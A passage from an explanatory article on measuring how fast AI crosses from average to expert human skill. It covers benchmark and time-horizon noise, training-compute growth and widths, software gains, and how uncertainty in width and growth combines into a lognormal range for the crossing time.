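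Removing the eight tests puts the human groups in a sensible order, but it also removes tests on which AI was furthest behind. The 29-month crossing time therefore applies to technical and scientific exam questions, not to human skill in general. A commenter on the lab's post objected that AI can't have passed all these groups when people in them still have jobs. The lab replied that its claim covers only accuracy on closed-ended tests.

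A separate scale for each ability would be more accurate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much of each ability a task demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more. With such scales, an analyst could find a crossing time for each ability. But each scale would need its own human scores, and most groups in the lab's study have only two to four scores on a single scale.

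### Noise in the AI's own score

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, but the standard errors of its scores are still around two to three points. An error of 2.5 points equals about three weeks of progress at the speed of early 2025, and almost four months at the speed since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score in these runs was 80%, which is within the error of the 81.2% mark. If its true score was 82%, AI crossed that mark on 24 February 2025 instead of 25 March.

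Evaluation settings can change a score more than chance does. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's average was 55%. Ten points was nearly three months of progress at the time. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings such as the wording of the prompt. The required answer format can also lower a score. One model, Yi-34B, scored 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often gave its answers in the wrong form. Gaps as large as ten points seem unusual for leading models, though. When Epoch AI checked the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, the largest difference from the reported score was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

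A score also depends on the inference budget, the amount of computing a model may use to answer. OpenAI raised o1-preview's score from 73.3% to 78.3% by taking the most common of 64 answers to each question. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 84.9% at low effort, 91.9% at high and 93.1% at maximum in Epoch AI's runs, according to LLM Reference. The gap between low and maximum effort equals about a year of progress at the recent speed. If testers use a small budget for models near the lower mark and a large one for those near the upper mark, the crossing will seem shorter than it was, because part of the gain came from the larger budget. Giving every model the same budget per question would avoid this.

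METR's time horizons are on a different kind of scale, because progress there multiplies the score instead of adding to it. An error by some factor has to be counted in doublings:

date error ≈ log₂(factor) × doubling time.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower limit is 1.4 doublings below the estimate and the upper limit is 2.1 doublings above it.

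| Doubling time | Lower limit | Upper limit | Whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (long-run trend) | 9 months behind | 14 months ahead | 23 months |
| 3.5 months (sixfold growth in 9 months) | 5 months behind | 7 months ahead | 12 months |

If this model was the first to reach an upper mark of 4 hours 49 minutes, AI could actually have reached it seven months earlier or five months later, even at the faster pace. A METR researcher wrote that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' estimates share some of the same errors. If every horizon were 30% too high, both crossing dates would be too early, but the crossing time would hardly change.

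Errors near the top of the test, however, affect the newest models most. METR had few long tasks, and none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. The difference came almost entirely from a few public tasks on which the model did unusually well. This is a difference of 0.74 doublings, or two and a half months at the faster pace.

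Task lengths are uncertain too. METR bases them on how long people take, or on estimates if nobody has completed the task. It calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest are probably those whose lengths METR has overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

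At the faster pace, a 30% reduction moves the crossing date 1.8 months later, and a 60% reduction moves it 4.6 months later. The correction has little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would move a recent upper crossing date later but leave an older lower one almost unchanged. Without the correction, the measured crossing time is probably a month or two too short.

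## Estimates of the compute width and of compute growth

Both inputs to the compute route are also uncertain. Estimates of the compute width for similar ranges of human skill run from less than half an order of magnitude (OOM) to more than five. Growth in raw training compute is better known, at about 0.7 OOM a year. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms and data, could be growing by 1 to 2.5 OOMs a year.

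### Comparing two models

The simplest way to estimate a width is to find a model near each mark and compare the two models' training compute. Judging roughly from their capability scores, GPT-4 was close to the skilled generalist on General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, and Grok 4 was close to the single domain expert. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a factor of 25, or 1.4 OOMs.

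But the width depends heavily on which models the analyst picks. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute, and using it for the upper mark halves the width to 0.7 OOM. Both figures also leave out better algorithms and data, which account for some of the improvement since GPT-4. An analyst can't tell from two models alone how much compute the same improvement would have taken with GPT-4's methods.

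Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing models that a developer trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. The comparison shows how much skill each OOM of compute adds. Dividing the gap between average and expert human skill by that amount gives the width in effective compute. If experts are three standard deviations above average and each OOM adds 1.5 standard deviations, the width is 2 OOMs.

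### Skill gained per OOM

Redwood Research estimates that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human skill, "with huge error bars". The table uses this figure, and the evidence behind it, to estimate the effective compute needed to go from average human skill to three standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 reaches.

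| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM | Width for three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | about 1 | about 3 OOMs |
| Training of AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 0.75 to 1.5 OOMs |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs |
| Redwood Research's overall estimate | 1.2 | 2.5 OOMs |

The exam evidence is the most relevant, because people and language models took the same tests. GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, a college admission test, to 1.9 on a school calculus exam, with an average of 1.2 over five exams. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-3.5, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. The estimated compute width could be as low as 1.6 OOMs using only the calculus exam, or as high as 9 OOMs using only the SAT.

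OpenAI's reasoning models may support a similar figure, depending on which compute is counted. On programming contests and a mathematics competition, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was better than o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Redwood Research takes this to mean compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers. If that stage was a tenth of o1's total, multiplying it by ten would raise the total by only 0.28 OOM, and the gain would be 3.6 standard deviations per OOM of total compute.

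AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, improved much faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about that of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best. Redwood Research counts this as a gain of roughly 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per OOM. But a single run can exaggerate the speed, because a model partway through training is often worse than a smaller one that finished training on the same compute. The program also searched through possible moves during play, and without that search the gain might be closer to 1 standard deviation per OOM.

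The brain-size figure requires a much longer extrapolation. A brain one standard deviation larger than average has about 12% more volume, and people with brains that size have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher on average. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 such steps, so if training compute is proportional to brain volume, an OOM of compute adds 6 standard deviations of IQ. If training data has to grow along with the model, ten times the compute allows a model only about three times as large, and the gain falls to 3 standard deviations. No human brain is close to ten times the average size, and the correlation may partly have other causes, such as ageing, which shrinks the brain and lowers IQ. Redwood Research gives this comparison little weight, though the comparison raises the overall estimate somewhat.

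Standard deviations may also be a poor unit near the top of the human range. Redwood Research proposes instead that each OOM improves a model's rank among professionals 20-fold, say from 2,000th to 100th. In a field of 2 million people, someone three standard deviations above the median ranks about 2,700th, and someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the field. Going from 2,700th to first takes 1.7 OOMs at 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, but 2.6 OOMs if rank improves 20-fold with each OOM. Redwood Research thinks the rank model may be more accurate for the best humans, since AI has historically taken longer to pass through that range than the standard-deviation model predicts.

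Another informal estimate, from 2026, uses IQ points, with 15 points to a standard deviation. A person typically needs about 50 more IQ points to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of answering a given question, and AI typically needs about 1 OOM of effective compute to go from 10% to 90% on a test. Treating the two as equivalent gives 50 IQ points per OOM, which the estimate widens to a range of 25 to 100. A human spread of 90 points, from three standard deviations below average to three above, would then be 0.9 to 3.6 OOMs wide. The distance from average to the top would be half that, or 0.45 to 1.8 OOMs.

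Actual IQ tests of AI suggest slower gains. On questions that the TrackingAI project keeps offline, the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew by 1 OOM a year, as the informal estimate assumes, that is 15 to 20 points per OOM, which is below that estimate's range. The rate may be low partly because AI's abilities are uneven, since a model that finds some questions unusually easy and others unusually hard will improve more slowly on the test as a whole. At that rate, going from average to three standard deviations above average would take 2.3 to 3 OOMs, close to Redwood Research's figure.

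All of these estimates are informed guesses. A developer could test them by training a series of models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then giving the models and a large sample of people the same questions. The questions should be unpublished because models have probably seen the answers to standard IQ tests in training. Comparing results question by question would also show whether one figure can describe many skills.

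### A width from capability scores

Existing test data allow a rougher version of this experiment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared four models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by one. Multiplying by ln 10 (about 2.3) gives 0.39 units per OOM.

The average human and the single domain expert are 1.99 units apart on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale. Dividing 1.99 by 0.39 gives a width of 5.1 OOMs, but the lab's units are smaller than the original ones. GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus are about 1.27 units apart on the lab's scale and about 0.98 on the original. At that ratio, the human gap is about 1.54 original units, which gives a width of about 4 OOMs.

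Used separately, the three generations give widths of 3.3 OOMs for Llama 2, 3.7 for the first Llama and 5.6 for Llama 3.1. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to exclude it. Even the lowest width is greater than Redwood Research's 2.5 OOMs, though the two estimates use different human marks, and each mark rests on only a few scores.

A single width may also hide large differences between skills. In *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the same lab calls putting people and AI on one scale "arguably quite objectionable" and uses four scales instead. On scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 was above all the human groups. On abstract puzzles, the best models of August 2026 had probably passed average people but not experts. However, the analysis had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker, and four of its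 ten runs placed the human groups differently.

### Growth depends on which models count

Growth in training compute is easier to estimate, because analysts can fit a line through many models. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, or 0.6 to 0.78 OOM a year.

The choice of models can matter more than that interval suggests. Epoch AI compared several choices using data up to May 2024. The last column shows how long it would take to cross a width of 2 OOMs of raw compute at each growth rate.

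| Models in the fit | Growth per year (90% interval) | OOMs per year | Time for 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models since 2010 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 0.61 | 3.3 years |
| Ten largest at any time, after 2018, with AlphaGo | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 0.52 | 3.9 years |
| Ten largest at any time, after 2018, without AlphaGo | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 0.62 | 3.2 years |
| All notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 0.98 | 2.0 years |
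| Ten largest language models, after mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 0.70 | 2.9 years |

Two versions of AlphaGo from 2017 account for the difference between the second and third rows. They used enormous amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because they were so unlike other models.

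The 9.5-fold rate is high because language models started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems until around 2020, after which their growth slowed. An analyst timing a recent crossing by language models should therefore use the last row. The faster rate might suit a crossing during the catch-up.

As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If compute grew fourfold a year, the largest model would have taken 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023. If it grew fivefold, the figure would be 3 × 10^25. GPT-4's estimated compute, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is between the two. But growth rates are much less certain over short periods. For all notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8, and many crossings take no longer than those 27 months.

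Growth in training compute could also slow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, or 0.4 OOM, down from a factor of about six in 2023. Developers can make training compute grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, by training for longer or putting a larger share of their chips into one run. If growth in training compute eventually fell to the same rate as chip sales, crossing a width of 2 OOMs would take five years instead of three.

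### Undisclosed compute

The most recent part of the trend is the least certain, because leading companies often don't publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth slowed or companies trained larger models without revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. Epoch AI also noted a year in which AI improved without much growth in training compute, which is some evidence for a slowdown.

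Outsiders can disagree about the size of a large training run even when they know of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suggestion that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. That tenfold difference equals 1.4 years of compute growth at the usual rate.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers fill such gaps. If a developer discloses a language model's size and training data, they can count the operations with

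training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data.

Otherwise they may multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. OpenAI's ImageGPT, for example, took about 2,500 chip-days on chips that can each do 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of top speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, and assuming 50% would raise the estimate by 0.22 OOM.

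Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by how far off it could be.

| Label | 90% interval | Error in OOMs | Equivalent growth at 0.7 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 years |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 1 | 1.4 years |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 1.5 | 2.1 years |

GPT-4 is in the last group, because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The width of 1.4 OOMs between GPT-4 and Grok 4 could therefore be from about zero to three OOMs, even if the figure for Grok 4 is exactly right. Such errors affect a growth rate much less, because fitting a line through dozens of models averages out the independent errors.

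Some compute estimates are unsuitable for measuring the width. When Epoch AI knows little about a model's hardware or size, it may infer the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. Using that estimate to find how much compute a score requires would be circular. Epoch AI marks these entries so that analysts can exclude them.

Estimates can also leave out some compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but analysts usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, or 1.5 OOMs less. If the model at the upper mark is distilled and the one at the lower mark isn't, the estimated width will be too small.

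### Errors that cancel and errors that grow

An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor does not change the width or the growth rate. If every estimate is three times the true value, models that took 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP appear to have taken 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26, which are still 2 OOMs apart. The trend line moves up by 0.48 OOM, but its slope stays the same.

If the overestimate grows over time, it inflates both the measured width and the measured growth rate. For example, if it increases by 0.1 OOM a year while true growth is 0.7 OOMs a year, AI takes 2.86 years to cross a true width of 2 OOMs. The error grows by 0.29 OOMs in that time, so the measured width is 2.29 OOMs and measured growth is 0.8 OOMs a year. Dividing the measured width by measured growth still gives 2.86 years. An analyst who combined the inflated growth rate with a correct width from another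 source would get 2 / 0.8, or 2.5 years. A growing undercount, for instance because distillation becomes more common, would reduce both the measured width and measured growth.

### Growth in effective compute

The widths from Redwood Research and the Llama models are measured in effective compute, so the growth rate must include gains from software. Estimates of those gains vary far more than estimates of growth in raw compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found an improvement of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, with results from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

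*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, has the highest central estimate. It tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels. That amount falls 60-fold a year by an average weighted by judgement, and 16-fold by the median across levels. These rates measure how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones, which distillation makes much easier. A crossing depends on the first model to pass the mark, which has no better model to learn from, so the 60-fold rate is probably too high for timing a crossing.

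Software gains may also depend on the amount of compute. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that for small models, at 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only about 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. Some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help more as models get larger. If raw compute stopped growing, measured software gains would probably slow too, so an analyst can't assume the two rates are independent. However, the experiments went up to only about 10^18 FLOP, so the results for today's largest models are extrapolations.

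Mixing raw and effective compute can cause a larger error than many of these disagreements. Redwood Research's figures, a width of 2.5 OOMs and growth of 1.2 OOMs a year in effective compute, give a crossing time of 2.1 years. Dividing the same width by raw compute growth of 0.7 OOMs a year gives 3.6 years, about 70% too long. Conversely, dividing the raw compute width of 1.4 OOMs between GPT-4 and Grok 4 by effective compute growth of 1.2 OOMs a year gives 1.2 years instead of 2.

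Two estimates in effective compute may not match either, because analysts measure the value of software differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* credits better software with the observed progress that more compute doesn't explain, so a smaller skill gain per OOM of compute means both a larger width and faster growth in effective compute. The table uses the 1.54-unit gap between the average human and the domain expert, and adds raw compute growth of 0.7 OOM a year to each software estimate.

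| Models used | Width | Software gain per year | Effective growth per year | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.3 OOMs | 4× | 1.3 OOMs | 2.6 years |
| First Llama | 3.7 OOMs | 5× | 1.4 OOMs | 2.7 years |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.6 OOMs | 20× | 2.0 OOMs | 2.8 years |

The widths differ by two thirds, but the crossing times are nearly the same. Using the width from Llama 3.1 with the growth rate from Llama 2 would give 4.3 years, and using the width from Llama 2 with the growth rate from Llama 3.1 would give 1.7. The agreement in the table doesn't confirm the crossing time, because all three rows use the same human marks and the same record of AI progress.

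## How uncertainty in width and growth spreads the computed time

If an analyst estimates the compute width at 2 OOMs but would not be surprised by 1 or 4, then at growth of 0.7 OOM a year the estimated crossing time is 2.9 years, with a range of 1.4 to 5.7. Uncertainty in growth usually widens this range. How much it does so depends on how well the analyst knows future growth and on whether errors in width and growth are correlated.

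### Turning the division into a subtraction

Variances are easier to combine for a difference than for a ratio. Taking natural logarithms of T = W / g gives

ln T = ln W − ln g.

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

Var(ln T) = Var(ln W) + Var(ln g) − 2 Cov(ln W, ln g).

The covariance is positive if W and g tend to be too high together, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low. If their errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the variances add. The formula is exact whenever W and g are always positive and their logarithms have finite variances.

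The square root of Var(ln T) is the log standard deviation of T, which measures errors as factors. A value of 0.1 means a typical error of about 10%, and 0.7 means about a factor of two.

Expressing errors as factors suits this calculation because the computed time is proportional to the width. Starting from 2.9 years, halving the width takes off 1.4 years, but doubling it adds 2.9. Errors that are symmetrical as factors are therefore lopsided in years, with a long tail towards slow crossings. If ln W and ln g are normally distributed and their errors are independent, ln T is normal too, so T has a lognormal distribution. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, explain that this shape arises when many small random effects multiply, just as a normal distribution arises when they add.

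### A width of 1 to 4 OOMs

Suppose the width is 2 OOMs of raw training compute, with a 90% range from 1 to 4, and that raw compute grows fivefold a year, with Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Suppose also that both inputs are lognormal and their errors are independent.

In a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle. The width's range extends by a factor of two either way, so its log standard deviation is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42. Growth of four- to sixfold is 0.602 to 0.778 OOM a year. The logarithm of the ratio between those limits is 0.257, and dividing it by 2 × 1.645 gives a log standard deviation of 0.08. Then

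Var(ln T) = 0.178 + 0.006 = 0.184,

and the log standard deviation of T is 0.43. The width supplies about 97% of the variance.

The median time is 2 / 0.699, or 2.9 years. The 90% range runs from 1.4 to 5.8 years, a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.43), or about 2.0, either side of the median.

| Summary | Crossing time |
|---|---|
| Peak of the distribution | 2.4 years |
| Median | 2.9 years |
| Mean | 3.1 years |
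| 90% range, with 5% beyond each end | 1.4 to 5.8 years |
| Shortest 90% range | 1.1 to 5.1 years |

The mean is higher than the median because the slow crossings in the tail raise it. For a lognormal distribution, the mean equals the median multiplied by e^(variance / 2), here a factor of 1.10. The median is the better estimate for a single crossing, since the true time is equally likely to be above or below it. Totals should be computed from the mean. If 20 tasks each had this distribution, their crossing times would add up to about 63 years on average, while adding 20 medians gives only 57.

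The two 90% ranges also differ because the distribution is lopsided. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) guide to calculating uncertainty, advises analysts to consider which range to use when a distribution isn't symmetrical. The shortest range leaves out about 1% of the probability at the fast end and 9% at the slow end. Someone worried about having too little warning would probably prefer the range with equal tails, because its lower limit is easy to interpret, with a 5% chance that the crossing takes less than 1.4 years.

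### An error in "fivefold"

A 20% error in yearly growth, from fivefold to sixfold, raises g by only 11%, from 0.699 to 0.778 OOM a year. Fourfold growth gives a g of 0.602 OOM a year, 14% lower than fivefold growth. A width of 2 OOMs therefore takes 2.6 years at sixfold growth and 3.3 years at fourfold growth.

If F is the factor by which compute grows each year, then g = ln F / ln 10, and for small errors

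proportional error in g ≈ proportional error in F / ln F.

If compute grows fivefold a year, ln F is 1.61, so a 10% error in F causes an error of about 6% in g. The error in g is larger when growth is slower. If compute grew by only a factor of 1.5 a year, ln F would be 0.41, and the same error in F would cause an error of about 25% in g.

An analyst who calculated the log standard deviation directly from "4 to 6" would get 0.12 instead of 0.08. This would more than double growth's contribution to the variance, but it hardly matters in the example because most of the variance comes from the width.

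### Past growth is not a forecast

The four- to sixfold interval measures how precisely a line fits past data. It does not account for possible changes in growth, so it is too narrow for a crossing that has not happened yet.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* can be used to check how well such intervals predicted later growth. For models released before GPT-3 in 2020, estimated growth in training compute was 6.9-fold a year among those that used the most (90% interval 5.9 to 8.0) and 3.2-fold among all notable models (2.7 to 3.8). Epoch AI describes recent growth as four- to fivefold a year, below the first interval and above the second. If the later rate is taken as 4.5-fold, the first central estimate was too high and the second too low, each by a factor of about 1.3 in OOMs per year.

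Growth at a single company is also less certain than growth across the industry. For OpenAI's largest models from 2017 to 2024, Epoch AI found fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval from threefold to tenfold. In OOMs per year, each end of that interval differs from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.45.

It therefore seems reasonable to start a forecast with a 90% range for g that extends a factor of 1.5 either way, from 0.47 to 1.05 OOMs a year, or about threefold to elevenfold annual growth. The standard deviation of ln g rises to ln 1.5 / 1.645, or 0.25, and the variance of ln T becomes 0.178 + 0.061, or 0.238. The 90% range for the crossing time widens to 1.3–6.4 years.

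| 90% range for growth | 90% range for time | Mean time | Width's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 1.4 to 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 100% |
| Four- to sixfold a year | 1.4 to 5.8 years | 3.1 years | 97% |
| Factor of 1.5 either way, in OOMs | 1.3 to 6.4 years | 3.2 years | 75% |
| Factor of 2 either way, in OOMs | 1.1 to 7.6 years | 3.4 years | 50% |

Even in the third row, better knowledge of the width would help more than better knowledge of the growth rate. Learning the growth rate exactly would narrow the range from 1.3–6.4 years to 1.4–5.7. Reducing the uncertainty in the width from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5, with growth as uncertain as before, would narrow it to 1.6–5.1. Training models of different sizes and giving them the same questions as a large sample of people would therefore be more useful than counting chips more precisely.

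The factor of 1.5 could still be too small. In the third row, training compute has only about a 1% chance of slowing to 0.40 OOM a year, Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. That chance seems too low for a crossing several years away. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also points to slower growth, estimating that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build more. On current trends OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The estimate applies more directly to a company's total stock than to the size of its training runs.

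### Why "3.2 years, plus or minus" fails

Researchers often report a mean and a standard deviation, and readers take two standard deviations either side of the mean as a 95% range. With growth uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the mean crossing time is 3.2 years and the ordinary standard deviation is 1.7 years. The range would then start slightly below zero, but a crossing time can't be negative.

Limpert and Stahel found the same problem throughout the scientific literature. One of their examples reported insulin concentrations in rats as 296 ± 172, which implies that about 4% of the rats had negative concentrations. Limpert and Stahel recommend giving the median and a factor to multiply and divide it by. For the crossing time, the median is 2.9 years and the factor is 1.6, the exponential of the log standard deviation. About two thirds of the probability is between 1.8 and 4.7 years. Squaring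 the factor gives a 95% range of about 1.1 to 7.6 years.

But a normal distribution fits the width better than a lognormal if the analyst obtains W by subtracting the logarithms of two models' training compute, because an error by some factor in either model's compute then adds to or subtracts from W instead of multiplying it. Suppose the two estimates are 2 OOMs apart and each has a 90% range of a factor of ten either way. If their errors are independent, they combine to 1.4 OOMs, so the 90% range for the width is 0.6 to 3.4 OOMs. At 0.7 OOM a year, the crossing takes 0.8 to 4.9 years, a range nearly symmetric around 2.9.

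That distribution also gives a 1% chance that the width is below zero. A negative width is possible because a newer model can beat an older one that took more compute to train, but this is another reason not to rely on just two models. A lognormal distribution works better for a width calculated by dividing a gap in human skill by the skill gained per OOM, because errors in both numbers are multiplicative.

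### When width and growth are too high together

The example treated errors in W and g as independent. If they are positively correlated, they partly cancel in the division. If ρ is the correlation between ln W and ln g, their covariance is ρ times the product of their standard deviations. When growth is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the median stays at 2.9 years but the range changes considerably.

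| Correlation ρ | Log standard deviation of T | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.58 | 1.1 to 7.5 years |
| 0 | 0.49 | 1.3 to 6.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.6 to 5.2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 2.0 to 4.2 years |

The estimates from Meta's Llama models show how strongly width and growth can be correlated when measured in effective compute. The widths were 3.3, 3.7 and 5.6 OOMs, with growth of 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0 OOMs a year. Across the three pairs, the variance of ln W is 0.077, the variance of ln g is 0.053, and twice their covariance is 0.128. The variance of ln T is therefore only 0.002, which means a typical difference of about 5% in T. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard deviation of 0.36 for ln T, seven times as large. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but the cause is known here, because a smaller gain in skill per OOM raises both the width and the estimated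 gain from software.

Width and growth are linked in the same way, though more weakly, when measured in raw compute. Better software supplies part of the improvement as AI passes from average to expert skill. If raw compute grows faster, software has less time to improve, so more of the improvement has to come from compute and the raw width is larger.

In the earlier case, software adds 0.5 OOM a year to raw growth of 0.7, so a raw width of 2 OOMs equals an effective width of 3.43. If raw growth fell to 0.5 OOM and software gains stayed the same, effective compute would grow by 1.0 OOM a year and the crossing would take 3.4 years. Raw compute would rise by only 1.7 OOMs in that time. An analyst who kept the raw width at 2 would get 4.0 years, overstating the effect of slower growth.

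In the example, this link alone implies a correlation of about 0.24, which would narrow the range from 1.3–6.4 years to 1.4–5.8 years. But if software gains depend on more compute for experiments, they would also slow down, and the crossing would take longer than 3.4 years.

### Growth close to zero

The choice of distribution matters most for g, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a very large result. A lognormal growth rate is always positive and rarely close to zero, while a normal one can be zero or negative.

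For notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval for yearly growth in compute was 1.5- to 11.8-fold, or 0.18 to 1.07 OOMs. If an analyst represents this as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.64 OOM and a standard deviation of 0.27, about 0.9% of the probability is below zero, where compute shrinks and the formula gives a negative time. Another 0.09% is between zero and 0.01 OOM a year, where crossing a width of 2 OOMs takes more than 200 years.

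Because of these extreme cases, the crossing time has no finite mean. Near zero, a growth rate between 0.005 and 0.01 is about twice as likely as one between 0.0025 and 0.005, but the crossing times are half as long. Each band therefore adds the same amount to the mean, here about a month and a half. Infinitely many such bands lie between any positive growth rate and zero, so the total grows without limit. Negative growth rates produce a negative total that also grows without limit, and the two don't cancel to any definite number.

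A computer simulation can hide this problem because it always prints an average. That average jumps whenever a draw falls very close to zero, however many draws there are. OIML's conditions for using simulation therefore include the existence of a mean and a variance. The median and other percentiles still exist and converge normally.

According to *Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006), an analyst can usually ignore the chance of the denominator reaching zero if its mean is more than four standard deviations above zero. The interval of four- to sixfold growth meets this condition, with a mean about 13 standard deviations above zero, but the short-run interval, with a mean only 2.4 above, does not. *Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (2024) gives a reassuring result from another field: real data on Hake's ratio, a measure of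 effect size, usually produce a nearly normal distribution even though the ratio has no finite mean in theory.

A lognormal distribution avoids the infinities, but it can hide the real possibility that a war or financial crisis stops training compute from growing. Giving a halt its own probability is clearer. If there is a 2% chance that growth stops before AI reaches the upper mark, the median in the wider example stays at about 2.9 years, but the upper limit of the 90% range rises from 6.4 to 7.1 years. With a 5% chance, the range has no upper limit. The mean is infinite at either probability, so an analyst should report the chance of a halt separately and give the mean only for outcomes without one.

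### Combining the worst cases

Dividing the lowest width by the highest growth rate, and the highest width by the lowest growth rate, overstates the range of computed times. With growth uncertain by a factor of 1.5, this gives 1 / 1.05 and 4 / 0.47, or about 1.0 to 8.6 years instead of 1.3 to 6.4.

That range is too wide for a 90% range because it combines two unlikely errors. The width has a 5% chance of being above 4 OOMs, and growth has a 5% chance of being below 0.47 OOM a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Many less extreme combinations also give times above 8.6 years, but the range still covers almost 98% of the probability.

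The shortcut adds the log standard deviations, 0.42 and 0.25, to get 0.67. If the errors are independent, the correct total is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.49. Simple addition would be right only if the correlation were −1, so that the width was always too high when growth was too low. The links between width and growth described above mostly make the correlation positive, so the shortcut overstates the spread even more.

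### A simulation anyone can run

A short simulation can check all these figures and can also handle distributions for which no simple formula exists. For each run, a spreadsheet or program draws two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then calculates

W = 2 × e^(0.421 × z₁)

g = 0.699 × e^(0.247 × z₂)

T = W / g.

The program sorts the times from a million runs. The 50,000th and 950,000th times mark the ends of the 90% range, which should be about 1.3 to 6.4 years, and the median should be about 2.9 years. According to OIML, an ordinary computer could run a simple model a million times in a few seconds even in 2008. Ten thousand runs are enough for a rough answer, but the upper limit could then easily be wrong by 0.1 years.

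To include a correlation ρ, the analyst replaces z₂ in the formula for g with

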